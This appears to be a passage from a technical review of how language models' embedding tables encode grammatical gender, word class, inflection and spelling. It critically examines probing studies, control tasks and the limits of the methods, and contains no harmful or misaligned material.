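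Minimal pairs could then test a noun's two vectors separately. If the model gives "parte" a higher probability after "la" than after "il", the difference must come from how the output vector of "parte" combines with what the layers compute from the article. A sentence such as "L'edizione venne rinviata" (the edition was postponed) tests the input vector. The article "l'" is the same for both genders, so the model can give "rinviata" a higher probability than the masculine "rinviato" only if it gets the gender from "edizione".

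Nobody appears to have done this for grammar, although several projects have come close. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding new tokens, mainly for Indian languages, to an untied model. The developers froze the layers and all the old rows and trained the new rows in both tables on about three billion tokens. But they trained the two tables together and did not compare them.

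*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) trained new embedding rows in a tied model for 600 billion tokens with everything else frozen. This recovered most of the performance lost in the vocabulary change, but recovering the rest required training the whole model. Because a tied model uses the same table for input and output, each update changes both roles, so this design can't separate them.

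*Token Distillation* (2025) comes closest to testing the input vectors alone. It learns input vectors for new tokens from the model's hidden states, and either handles the output vectors in a separate step or sets them to zero. However, it is meant for adding tokens to a vocabulary and doesn't compare how much grammar the input and output vectors contain.

Other studies have separated the tables but also trained the layers. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) compared tied and untied versions of a multilingual BERT-style model. The untied version averaged 62.7 on a set of cross-lingual tasks, and the tied version averaged 62.3. *Leviathan* (2026) replaced the input table with a learned function, kept a separate output matrix, and got a lower loss than tied models of 200 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Neither result shows which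 table holds the grammar, because the layers could adapt to the change.

Zhong and Andreas trained the input and output vectors separately while keeping the other layers frozen, but those layers were random and the tasks were artificial. One task, modular addition, required training both sets of vectors. Agreement may also require both, because the model has to get a noun's gender from its input vector and use an output vector to score the word that agrees with it.

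## Grammatical gender in noun vectors and the articles beside them

Grammatical gender divides a language's nouns into classes, and a noun's class affects the form of the words around it. French has two classes, masculine and feminine. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat (2020), in *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender*, give the example of "un grand livre est tombé" (a big book fell) and "une grande table est tombée" (a big table fell). The article, the adjective and the participle all change with the noun, although nothing about books or tables explains why one is masculine and the other feminine. Gender is therefore a good test of whether a vector encodes grammar separately from meaning, because a vector that encoded only what a table is would not reveal that the French word is feminine.

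### How articles pull nouns together

In Italian, many of the words that shape a noun's vector agree with the noun. Two feminine nouns therefore share some of their neighbours even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose someone counts the words near three Italian nouns and uses the counts as vectors:

| | il (the, masculine) | la (the, feminine) | Reading words | Kitchen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
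| libro (book) | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| rivista (magazine) | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| coltello (knife) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each vector has length √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the cosine similarities are:

cos(libro, rivista) = (6 × 6) / (10 × 10) = 0.36

cos(libro, coltello) = (8 × 8) / (10 × 10) = 0.64

The vector for "libro" (book) is closer to the vector for "coltello" (knife) than to the one for magazine, because "libro" and "coltello" are both masculine and take the same article. If we delete the two article columns, book and magazine score 1, and book and knife score 0. In real text, thousands of other context words dilute the effect of the articles, and we need an experiment to find out how much of it remains.

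### Italian and German compared with English

Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, measured the effect on 529 pairs of inanimate nouns from a standard list that exists in English, Italian and German. They trained word2vec vectors on each language's Wikipedia and compared the average similarity of same-gender and different-gender pairs. Same-gender pairs might be closer in meaning, so they also measured the similarity of the pairs' English translations.

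These vectors show how much information the text around a noun provides about its gender. They were never part of a language model, so they don't show how much of that information GPT-2 or a newer model stores.

| | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| The same pairs in English | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| Italian, without gender cues in the context | 0.434 | 0.421 | 0.013 |
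| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| The same pairs in English | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |
| German, without gender cues in the context | 0.478 | 0.435 | 0.043 |

The English figures matter most for German, because more than half of the German gap also appears in English. English nouns have no gender, so that part of the gap must come from the meanings of the nouns in the two groups. Subtracting the English figures leaves a gap of 0.033 for German and 0.048 for Italian.

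These differences are small but large enough to change a word's nearest neighbours. The ten nearest neighbours of the masculine "vaso" (jar) were all masculine. After Gonen and colleagues removed the gender cues, four feminine words entered the list: "ciotola" and "scodella" (both bowls), "bacinella" (basin) and "brocca" (pitcher). They replaced words including "vassoio" (tray) and "coperchio" (cover).

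To remove the cues, Gonen and colleagues changed only the words around the nouns during training. They switched every context word to its feminine form in Italian and to its dictionary form in German. This removed 92% of the excess gap in Italian and all of it in German, which is strong evidence that agreement caused the excess.

Removing the gender signal from articles took careful work, because small errors can preserve it. For example, the Italian "delle" (of the, feminine plural) has two masculine counterparts, the common "dei" and the rarer "degli". If a program always converts "delle" to "degli", feminine nouns appear beside "degli" unusually often, which still reveals their gender. Without fixes for such errors, the Italian correction removed only 35% of the gap.

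Erasing gender from the finished vectors worked much worse. Gonen and colleagues borrowed a method for reducing gender stereotypes, which finds a direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and sets every noun's component along it to zero. The Italian gap shrank only from 0.057 to 0.049. They concluded that gender information is deeply embedded in the vectors. Another possible explanation is that the direction was the wrong one, since the difference between "he" and "she" concerns people and need not match the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for objects.

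Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, avoid that problem by estimating the direction from about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. But they use the final layer of BERT-type models and put the nouns in template sentences whose determiners agree with them, so the gender information in the vectors may come from the article.

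Removing the gender cues also made the word2vec vectors slightly better at representing meaning. On two sets of human similarity ratings, the Italian scores rose from 0.280 to 0.288 and from 0.548 to 0.577, and the German scores rose from 0.343 to 0.356 and from 0.547 to 0.553. Gonen and colleagues also aligned the vectors with English ones and used them to look up translations. Removing the cues raised accuracy by 1.3 points in both directions for Italian. For German, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points into English and 1.3 points from English.

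All eight changes are improvements, but the list is so short that a point of translation accuracy is only a few words. The improvements suggest that gender information interferes when vectors are used only to compare meanings, though the same information helps a language model choose between "il" and "la".

### Reading gender with a classifier

*An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings* (Veeman and Basirat, 2020) tested whether a classifier could identify the gender of individual nouns, which can't be determined from average similarities. It studied Swedish, Danish and Dutch, which divide most nouns into common gender (also called uter) and neuter. In Swedish, "a big horse" is "en stor häst" (common) and "a big apple" is "ett stort äpple" (neuter).

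They took published word vectors for between 4,500 and 7,200 nouns per language, trained a small neural network on 90% of the nouns and tested it on the rest. The vectors of the three languages had already been aligned in one space, so they could also test each classifier on the other two languages:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Swedish | Tested on Danish | Tested on Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
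| Swedish | 93.6% | 73.9% | 73.4% |
| Danish | 81.2% | 91.8% | 78.5% |
| Dutch | 71.3% | 78.5% | 93.3% |
| None (always guessing common gender) | 74% | 68% | 75% |

Within each language, the classifiers did far better than guessing. Across languages, the comparison depends on the method of guessing. Veeman and Basirat used random guesses in proportion to class size, which would be right about 60% of the time. All six transfers beat their baseline, and from this they concluded that the three languages encode gender similarly to some degree. But always guessing common gender would be more accurate than the Swedish classifier on Dutch and the Dutch classifier on Swedish. The overlap is clearer between Danish and each of the other two languages.

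Even that overlap may come from meaning. The word for "house" is neuter in all three languages ("hus", "hus" and "huis"), and translations lie close together in an aligned space. A classifier trained to label Danish "hus" as neuter could therefore label Dutch "huis" correctly just because the two words mean the same thing. Testing only on nouns whose translations have a different gender would rule this out.

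Veeman and Basirat then trained new Swedish fastText vectors on Wikipedia, first with the articles in the text and then with all of them deleted. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 85.6%. When they instead reduced every word to its stem, accuracy was 84.7%. They conclude that a large part of the gender information comes from the relationship between nouns and articles. But always guessing the larger class gives about 70%, so deleting the articles reduced the classifier's lead over that baseline from 21 points to 16, or by about a quarter.

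Unlike the toy example, Swedish has clues to gender besides the articles. Adjectives such as "stort" still agree with the noun. FastText can also pick up the noun's ending from its letter sequences. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat note that Swedish nouns ending in "-eri" are usually neuter and those ending in "-het" usually have common gender. Meaning helps too, since most nouns for people have common gender.

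### Why context lowered the score

Veeman and Basirat could predict a noun's gender less accurately from contextual vectors than from static ones, even though the article is often in the same sentence. They used a Swedish version of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Accuracy was 93.8% with the vectors at the bottom of the model, which do not depend on the sentence. It fell to 92.1% after one contextual layer and 91.2% after two. They argue that the added information about meaning acted as noise.

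The design may also have favoured the bottom vectors, because ELMo computes them partly from a word's letters and Swedish attaches its definite article to the end of the noun. "The horse" is "hästen" and "the apple" is "äpplet", so the last letters can indicate the noun's gender.

Repeated nouns could also be a problem. The test used over 10,000 vectors from sentences, about twice the number of different Swedish nouns in the earlier experiment, and split them at random into training and test sets. If a noun appeared in both sets, the classifier could memorize its bottom vector. The drop of 2.6 points is therefore weak evidence that context makes gender harder to detect.

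### Vectors without agreement or spelling

Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, removed both kinds of clue. The study examined a claim from psychology that speakers describe objects in ways that fit the grammatical gender of the nouns. The word for "key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, and in one much-cited experiment German speakers called keys "hard" and "heavy" while Spanish speakers called them "beautiful" and "elegant". If people also write this way, the words around a noun should reveal its gender even after all visible agreement is removed.

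Kann reduced the words in the Bulgarian, French, Hebrew, Italian, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Slovak and Spanish Wikipedias to their dictionary forms. In Spanish, this turns "la llave bonita" (the pretty key) into "el llave bonito". The vectors came from word2vec, which treats each word as an indivisible unit, so they could not reflect spelling. Kann trained classifiers to tell masculine from feminine nouns and tested them on common inanimate nouns that were not in the training data.

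With the original context words, the classifiers beat always guessing the more common gender by up to 30 points, but with dictionary forms they did not do significantly better than that in any of the nine languages. In a second test, Kann rotated the vectors so that a single number captured as much of the gender difference as possible, then correlated that number with the true gender of new nouns. Reducing the text to dictionary forms lowered the correlation from 0.83 to 0.03 in Italian and from 0.85 to 0.07 in Spanish.

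For everyday objects, nearly all the gender information in these vectors comes from agreement. The test lists were short, so the tests could have missed a weak remaining signal. In one condition, Kann reduced all words except nouns to their dictionary forms, and the correlation was 0.42 in Russian and 0.33 in Slovak, although the paper reports no significant correlation there either.

Grammatical case could produce such a signal even without agreement or stereotypes. In both languages, a masculine noun for a thing usually has the same form as subject and as object, while a feminine noun in "-a" changes its ending. The masculine forms on the test list therefore occur in more grammatical roles than the feminine forms.

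Kann's result is compatible with the 85.6% that Veeman and Basirat measured without articles, because their Swedish vectors could still reflect adjectives and spelling, and their nouns included words for people.

### Gender in a language model's own embeddings

Nobody seems to have published a direct probe of noun gender in the input embeddings of a large recent model. Some studies that appear to do this measure something else. In *What do BERT word embeddings learn about the French language?*, Goliakova and Langlois gave ten BERT-type models one French word at a time and tried to predict its gender from the last layer's output. Accuracy for nouns ranged from 52% to 90%, but these vectors were not input embeddings, because each word had passed through all the model's layers, even without surrounding words.

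The nearest thing to a test of the embeddings comes from Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*. They trained a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. Both models had tied embeddings and a vocabulary of whole words. The researchers then taught the models the gender of new nouns by changing nothing but the embedding table:

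1. They created a vector for a new noun by averaging those of a feminine and a masculine noun with similar meanings, such as "bague" (ring) and "bracelet".
2. They updated the table once, using between one and ten sentences that revealed a gender, such as "je vois la …" (I see the …) followed by the new noun.
3. They tested the noun in a different construction, such as "je ne vois pas de …" (I don't see a …), and checked whether the model gave "vert" or "verte" (green) the higher probability.

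After a single training sentence, the LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for nouns introduced as masculine and 82.4% for those introduced as feminine. After five sentences, the transformer reached 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones. On real nouns, the LSTM averaged 96.4% and the transformer 91.6%. Since the layers were frozen, a small change to the embeddings was enough to change a noun's gender, and the change carried over to another construction.

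The noun's vector probably acquired gender information through its output role. In "je vois la …", only the end of the sentence follows the noun, so the evidence of gender comes from predicting the noun after "la". Because the input and output embeddings are tied, this prediction updates the same vector that the layers later use as input when the model predicts "vert" or "verte". In a model with separate input and output tables, the same sentence would probably add very little gender information to the noun's input vector.

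Other training sentences put the agreeing word after the noun, as in "je vois l'… noire" (I see the black …), where "l'" is the same for both genders. The researchers then tested the noun with "lequel" or "laquelle" (which). Feminine nouns were no longer at a clear disadvantage in this version, possibly because the gender information reached the input role directly, although the test construction was also different.

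Sukumaran and colleagues updated the whole embedding table, so they warn that the noun's own vector may not be the main carrier of gender. In the transformer, the vector for "le" changed considerably even when the training sentences were feminine and didn't contain it. But "le" doesn't occur in "je ne vois pas de …" either, so its vector can't affect the choice between "vert" and "verte" in that sentence, though the vectors of the other words could. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with updates to the noun's vector alone, which would settle the question.

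### Number, endings and frequency

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) covers grammatical number in much larger models, such as Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but does not separate it from other inflections. Its linear probes were trained to recognize English inflections in general, including singular and plural, tense and other features. At the models' lowest level, the probes' accuracy was between about 90% and 94%.

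For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 93.6% on the real labels and about 80.5% in their control, which gave every word form a random label. A probe can only predict random labels reliably for words in its training set, so many test words must also have been in that set. Accuracy on the real labels could therefore be much lower than 93.6% for new words. A quarter of the way up the model, the gap in accuracy between real and random labels grew from 13 to 47 points.

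Word endings create another problem in models that split words into several tokens. Li and Subramani used the vector of a word's last token, which may be little more than the ending if the word is plural. Dang found in *Morphological Knowledge in Multilingual Large Language Models* that the last token carries most of the information about a word's form in contextual vectors from 17 languages. An Italian noun ending in "-zione" is feminine, and one ending in "-mento" is nearly always masculine. If the ending is a separate token, a probe can predict the gender correctly even if the model has stored nothing about that noun.

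A study of gender in a modern embedding table could avoid this by using single-token nouns, including some whose endings suggest the wrong gender, such as the feminine "mano" (hand) and the masculine "problema" (problem). It would also need to keep test nouns out of the probe's training set and match masculine and feminine nouns for frequency. The French experiment used whole words and nouns of similar frequency, so neither endings nor rarity can easily explain its masculine bias.

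### Knowing a noun's gender and producing agreement

A model can have a noun's gender in its embedding and still write the wrong adjective, or write the right adjective without knowing the noun's gender. Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, separated the two sources of information by training a small transformer on artificial French. Some nouns always occurred with words that reveal gender, and others only with words that don't, such as "chaque" (each) and "leur" (their). A probe then had to identify the gender of nouns it had not been trained on, using the model's last layer:

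| | Test phrase hides gender | Test phrase reveals gender |
|---|---|---|
| Training text hid the noun's gender | 50.4% | 95.8% |
| Training text revealed the noun's gender | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The 99.3% result shows that the model had stored the gender of individual nouns, because nothing else in the test phrase indicated it. The gender could be in the noun's embedding or in what the layers had learned to compute from that embedding. The 95.8% result shows that the model didn't need a stored gender when the neighbouring words supplied one. A correct adjective after "la" and a noun is therefore poor evidence about the noun's vector, since the model may have taken the gender from the article.

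The opposite case occurred in the French transformer, whose accuracy with real nouns fell by more than 10% as the number of words between the noun and the agreeing word grew from zero to six. A noun's embedding is the same at any distance, so the loss must have happened in the layers. Likewise, GPT-2's use of the masculine "distribuito" with the feminine "parte" doesn't show that the new Italian vector for "parte" lacked gender information.

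## Probes for word class, inflection and spelling

A probe takes only the embeddings as input, so it can't get its answers from a nearby article, as a model can when it chooses the correct form of an adjective. But with static embeddings, a badly designed test can give a score above 90% even if the vectors contain no grammatical information.

### Fitting a linear probe

Li and Subramani, who probed the inflection of English words, fitted their linear probes with ridge regression, which finds all the weights in one calculation:

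W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

- X contains the training vectors, one per row. With m examples and d numbers per vector, it has m rows and d columns.
- Y contains the correct answers. It has one column per class, with a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 in the others.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- λ is a small positive number (0.01 in this study) that keeps the weights small, so that a few unusual examples don't distort them.
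- W is the result, a table of weights with d rows and one column per class.

Multiplying a new vector by W gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the probe's answer.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers. "Dog" is (2, 0) and a noun, "eat" is (0, 1) and a verb, and λ is 1. Writing diag(a, b) for a two-by-two table with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the calculation is:

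XᵀX + λI = diag(5, 2)

XᵀY = diag(2, 1)

W = diag(2/5, 1/2) = diag(0.4, 0.5)

A new word, "cat", has the vector (1.8, 0.4). It scores 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 as a noun and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 as a verb, so the probe labels it a noun.

Researchers often train a small neural network on the same data for comparison, because it can find patterns that no weighted sum captures. If the network does no better than the linear probe, a weighted sum is probably enough to recover the property.

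### Words in both training and test data

The probe labelled "cat" correctly because the vector for "cat" resembles the vector for "dog". If "dog" had been in the test, the probe would have labelled it correctly whatever the vectors contained, because its training data included that exact vector with the correct label.

Memorisation is most serious with static embeddings, because every occurrence of a word has the same vector. If a researcher splits a text by sentence, most of the words in the test sentences will also be in the training sentences. A probe can then score well by memorising thousands of vectors and their labels, and it could do the same if the vectors were random.

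The simplest remedy is to split the data by word, so that no test word occurs in training. Keeping all forms of a word in the same split is safer still, because a probe trained on "walks" has an unfair advantage when tested on "walk".

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes another remedy, the control task. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be class 5 and "walked" always class 2. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can beat guessing only by memorising each word's label. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones has a selectivity (the difference between the two) of only five points, so its 95% is poor evidence that the embeddings encode grammar.

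For static embeddings, strictly separating the training and test sets by word makes the control task nearly redundant, because a probe can only guess the arbitrary label of a word it has never seen. The control matters most when the same words are in both sets. It also matters more for wide embeddings, because a linear probe can usually reproduce arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about twice as many words as each vector has numbers. That is roughly 1,500 words for vectors of 768 numbers and 8,200 for vectors of 4,096.

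### The ceiling for ambiguous words

Ambiguity, by contrast, limits how high a probe can score. Suppose "run" is a verb in 60% of its occurrences and a noun in the other 40%. Its embedding is the same in every occurrence, so a probe has to give the same answer each time. It does best by always answering "verb", which is right 60% of the time. Neither a more flexible probe nor a vector with more grammatical information can improve on this.

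For a whole text, the ceiling is:

highest possible accuracy = Σ_w f(w) · max_c P(c | w)

Here f(w) is the share of test tokens that are word w, and P(c | w) is the share of that word's occurrences that belong to class c. If 80% of the tokens are unambiguous words and the other 20% are words like "run", the ceiling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. A probe with 91% accuracy would then be only one percentage point below the ceiling.

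A list of each word's most frequent class would reach the ceiling exactly, so it's a useful comparison for any probe of static embeddings. The ceiling also affects comparisons between layers. If accuracy rises from 92% at the embeddings to 97% after a few layers, the layers may only have used context to distinguish the noun "run" from the verb, without adding any general knowledge about word classes.

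### Word class in Dutch

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained probes on BERTje and multilingual BERT (mBERT), which was pretrained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. De Vries and Nissim later interpreted their GPT-2 results as confirming this study.

Each model got 13 probes, one for the embeddings and one for each of its 12 layers. The probes learned 16 word classes from about 75,000 tokens of Dutch Wikipedia text and were tested on 11,581 tokens. When a word consisted of several pieces, a small recurrent network first combined them, so even the embedding probe had access to the whole word.

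The paper does not give the embedding layer's accuracy as a number, but all 26 probes labelled the same 85% of the test tokens correctly, so both embedding probes scored at least 85%. A probe can therefore find the word class of most Dutch tokens without any context.

The probe's 85% accuracy doesn't show that the vectors group words by class, because it could have got many of those answers right by memorising common words and punctuation marks. De Vries and colleagues used the standard split of the text, which lets the same words appear in both the training and test data, and they ran no control task.

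They based their results for each class on the remaining 1,720 tokens, which at least one probe got wrong. These are the hard cases, so the results show how the classes differ from layer to layer rather than how accurate the probes were overall:

| Word class | Scores from the embeddings upwards |
|---|---|
| Closed classes, such as determiners | rise for about six layers, then level off |
| Nouns and proper nouns | rise quickly, then stay fairly stable |
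| Verbs | keep rising for longer than nouns |
| Adjectives and adverbs | fall in the later layers |

Some of the mistakes in early layers are what one would expect from vectors without context. The mBERT probe initially labelled "Agt" as a verb, although it was part of the surname Van Agt. The BERTje probe labelled the adjective "Federale" (federal) as a proper noun, perhaps because of the capital letter. Context could also introduce errors. "Maar" can be a conjunction (but) or an adverb (only), and in one sentence the BERTje probes labelled it correctly at the embeddings but incorrectly in layers 4, 5 and 10.

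De Vries and colleagues let a probe combine all the layers, and it gave the embeddings more weight in BERTje than in mBERT. They suggest that mBERT's embeddings are more ambiguous because its languages share tokens. "Die", for example, is a pronoun or determiner in Dutch, an article in German and a verb in English, and mBERT has only one vector for all three. Sharing tokens therefore limits how accurately a probe can classify words in each language from the embeddings alone.

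### Inflection in English

The first version of the inflection study, from 2025, covers 16 models and only English. The final version, which Li and Subramani published in July 2026, covers 25 models and six languages. Its title has "Inflectional Features" instead of "Inflectional Morphology".

The first version reports that probes recognised English inflections with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer. It reports selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflections, especially in later layers, but near zero for lemmas, where the probe had to identify the dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked"). The detailed results in the final version show that these figures are misleading about the embeddings.

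The English test used 54,816 examples of nouns, verbs and adjectives. The probe chose among eight labels, such as "singular noun" and "base form of a verb", so the test was partly one of word class. Always answering "singular noun" would be right 36% of the time. The examples contained only 11,720 different word forms, so each form occurred about 4.7 times on average, and the same form could appear in both the training and test data.

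These are the linear probes' results at the lowest layer of six models, with selectivity a quarter of the way up the layers for comparison. The accuracy on arbitrary labels is the accuracy on the real labels minus the selectivity.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity | Selectivity a quarter of the way up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 93.9% | 59.2% | 34.7 | 57.6 |
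| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 92.9% | 64.0% | 28.9 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 93.6% | 80.5% | 13.1 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 89.7% | 76.9% | 12.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 91.2% | 87.1% | 4.1 | 51.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 1.7 | 34.7 |

The Pythia probe did almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones. Pythia's embeddings may still encode inflection, because vectors with 4,096 numbers make it easy for a probe to memorise labels for thousands of words, and the test can't detect grammar when a probe can do that. The differences in selectivity between models probably depend more on the width of their vectors than on how much grammar the vectors contain.

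Selectivity also rises in higher layers mostly because probes become worse at memorising words. In Gemma, accuracy on the real labels rose by about four points over the first quarter of the model, while accuracy on the arbitrary labels fell by about 30. Once the vectors include context, two occurrences of "walked" no longer have the same vector, so a probe can't memorise the word as easily.

Probes of Pythia at different stages of training are further evidence that accuracy alone means little here. Li and Subramani probed versions of the model saved from the first training step onward, and accuracy on inflection was high throughout, even though a model has learned almost nothing about English after one step. Selectivity, however, differed between the early and later versions.

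At the lowest level, probes with a hidden layer reached at most 94.4%, hardly more than the best linear probe (94.2%), though a few scored far lower. "Walk" can be a verb or a singular noun, and "walked" can be a past tense or a participle. No probe can distinguish these uses using only the embedding, so ambiguity limits how accurate a probe can be. Li and Subramani do not calculate this limit, but it would explain why the scores stop at about the same point despite the large differences between the models.

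The near-zero selectivity for lemmas largely results from the task, which had 7,848 lemmas to choose from. A probe can't predict a lemma that was missing from its training data, so it has to memorize the real labels as well as the arbitrary ones. Li and Subramani call the result unsurprising for this reason. With linear probes, however, selectivity reached 18 points in the middle and upper layers of English models and 22 in Russian, but stayed at about zero in Chinese. A better test of whether embeddings link "walk" with "walked" would be to train a probe to detect whether two words are forms of the same lemma, then evaluate it only on lemmas that were not in its training data.

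### Is the lowest level the raw embedding?

Li and Subramani label the lowest level "0%" depth but don't specify whether it is the embedding or the output of the first transformer layer. The results for other languages indicate that it is the embedding.

The two sizes of Qwen2.5 have separately trained embeddings and layers, yet at this level their linear probes scored within a tenth of a point of each other in French, German and Russian. In Russian, for example, both scored 85.0% on inflection and 31.5% on lemmas. This suggests that the vectors had not yet been through a layer and do little more than identify tokens, since both models split the words into the same tokens. Vectors that had passed through separately trained layers would be unlikely to produce such similar scores.

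The low score for Russian lemmas also fits. Qwen2.5 splits many Russian words into fragments, and the probes received only the last one. An embedding contains nothing about the fragments before it, but attention can bring that information in. A quarter of the way up the larger model, accuracy on lemmas had risen from 31.5% to 96.0%. (For GPT-2 and BERT, the lowest level probably also includes the vector for the token's position, since the software library that Li and Subramani used adds it before reporting any values.)

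The fragments matter for grammar as well. Li and Subramani also tested Goldfish, a family of small models that each learn one language and have a vocabulary made for it:

| Language | Inflection, Goldfish | Inflection, Qwen2.5-7B | Lemma, Goldfish | Lemma, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 92.4% | 79.3% | 88.8% | 54.1% |
| German | 91.1% | 74.4% | 88.6% | 48.0% |
| Russian | 93.2% | 85.0% | 89.6% | 31.5% |
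| Chinese | 91.1% | 89.3% | 97.2% | 88.3% |

The range of 0.9 to 1.0 therefore doesn't hold outside English for the embeddings of a multilingual model. In Russian, the last fragment of a word split by Qwen's tokenizer was often enough to identify the inflection but not the word, presumably because the fragment was often just the ending.

Selectivity for Russian inflection was nevertheless 51.7 points at this level, compared with 5.9 for the same model in English. The Russian figure was high partly because the vectors lacked information about the word. The arbitrary labels belonged to whole words, and a probe that receives only an ending can't memorise them. The higher selectivity therefore doesn't show that Qwen's Russian embeddings contain more grammar.

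In a separate test of English embeddings, Li and Subramani solved analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to …" by adding and subtracting vectors. Using a whole word's own vector worked much better than averaging the vectors of its fragments. If this carries over to inflection, the embeddings of fragments will poorly reflect what a model has stored about whole words.

### Letters in the embeddings

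A model receives "cat" as a single token number, with no indication that the word contains an "a". In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) tested whether the embeddings contain this information anyway. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a small neural network to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter.

To avoid the problem of memorised words, they kept every form of a lemma in the same part of the data, so a probe trained on "walk" was never tested on "walked". For each letter, half of the tokens contained it. As a control, they ran the same test on random vectors. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed letters. Guessing gives about 50.

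| Embeddings | Score | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (with capital letters) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe | 67.6 | 49.6 |

GPT-J is an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, and GloVe is an older set of word vectors that doesn't come from a language model. Probes did no better than guessing on the random vectors, so they must have relied on something in the trained embeddings. On a multilingual model, probes for Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari letters scored between 76 and 81, though without the separation by lemma.

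Word class could explain part of this. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, because so many end in "-ly". A probe that detected adverbs could predict a "y" in all of them and usually be right. To test this, Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on grammatical features such as word class instead of embeddings. These probes did much better than the probes trained on random vectors, but not well enough to account for all the information about letters in GPT-J's embeddings.

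Alphabetical word lists in the training text don't fully explain this either. They would mainly help with first letters, yet the GPT-J probes found 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and still did better than guessing on letters after the tenth. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that inconsistent splitting also helps. Depending on spaces and spelling, a word may be a single token in one place and several fragments in another, and a model that encounters both versions in similar contexts can learn to associate them. In an experiment with simple word vectors, making the splitting more variable changed how much information about letters the vectors contained.

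The overlap between spelling and grammar also makes probes for inflection harder to interpret. If an embedding encodes a word's last letters, a probe can identify many past tenses by "-ed" and many plurals by "-s", even if the model has not grouped those words by grammar. Exceptions to these spelling patterns would help to separate spelling from grammar. If a probe trained on regular verbs and nouns has found tense and number, it should still classify "went" as a past tense and "mice" as a plural, and should not label "bed" a past tense or "lens" a plural.

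Two researchers, writing as MW and JB on the web forum LessWrong, repeated the letter test with linear probes. Their scores were close to those of the neural networks, so a weighted sum is enough to find most letters. They also trained probes for the first letter. For each token, they predicted the letter whose probe weights had the highest cosine similarity with the embedding, and they were right for about 98.7% of tokens.

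That figure covers all 46,893 tokens made up of English letters, apparently including those used to train the probe. Memorisation can't explain much of it, since a probe with 4,096 weights is far too small to store arbitrary answers for that many tokens. Other linear probes recognised capital letters, token length and endings such as "ing".

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

GPT-J makes little use of some of this information, even though a simple probe can find it in the embeddings. When MW and JB asked it whether a word contained a certain letter and allowed only "Y" or "N" as an answer, it did hardly better than guessing and mostly answered "Y". It could often spell the same words correctly when allowed to write out the letters one by one.

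It was much better at first letters, naming about 96.7% correctly. To find out whether it relied on the same directions as the probes, MW and JB changed the embeddings of over 1,000 tokens before GPT-J processed them. If e is a token's embedding and w is the weight vector of the probe for its first letter, the two changes were:

removal: e − (e · w / w · w) w

reflection: e − 2 (e · w / w · w) w

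Removal leaves the vector with no component along w, and reflection gives it an equally large component in the opposite direction. MW and JB then compared GPT-J's answers with those of the probes:

| Embedding | Probes pick the right first letter | GPT-J names the right first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| After removal | 74.4% | 94.5% |
| After reflection | 2.5% | 74.8% |

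The probes did fairly well after removal because most embeddings have a slightly negative similarity with the probes for all the wrong letters, so a similarity of zero with the probe for the right letter is still the highest. MW and JB therefore suspected that GPT-J also compares the 26 directions with one another.

After reflection, the probes were almost always wrong, but GPT-J still got the first letter right for three-quarters of the tokens, so it must have used something else in the embedding. This suggests that the probe direction is at most part of the explanation. The direction does seem to matter, because reflecting it caused many new mistakes, and 91% of the wrong answers were other letters from the same token.

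Li and Subramani tried something similar with inflection. They added a vector that pointed towards the average of another inflection, such as the past tense, and in most models this changed the predicted inflection at least 98% of the time. However, the predictions came from their probe, not the models. Pushing a vector far enough in the right direction will nearly always change a linear probe's answer, so the experiment does not show that the models would have written different words. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not test the models' output.

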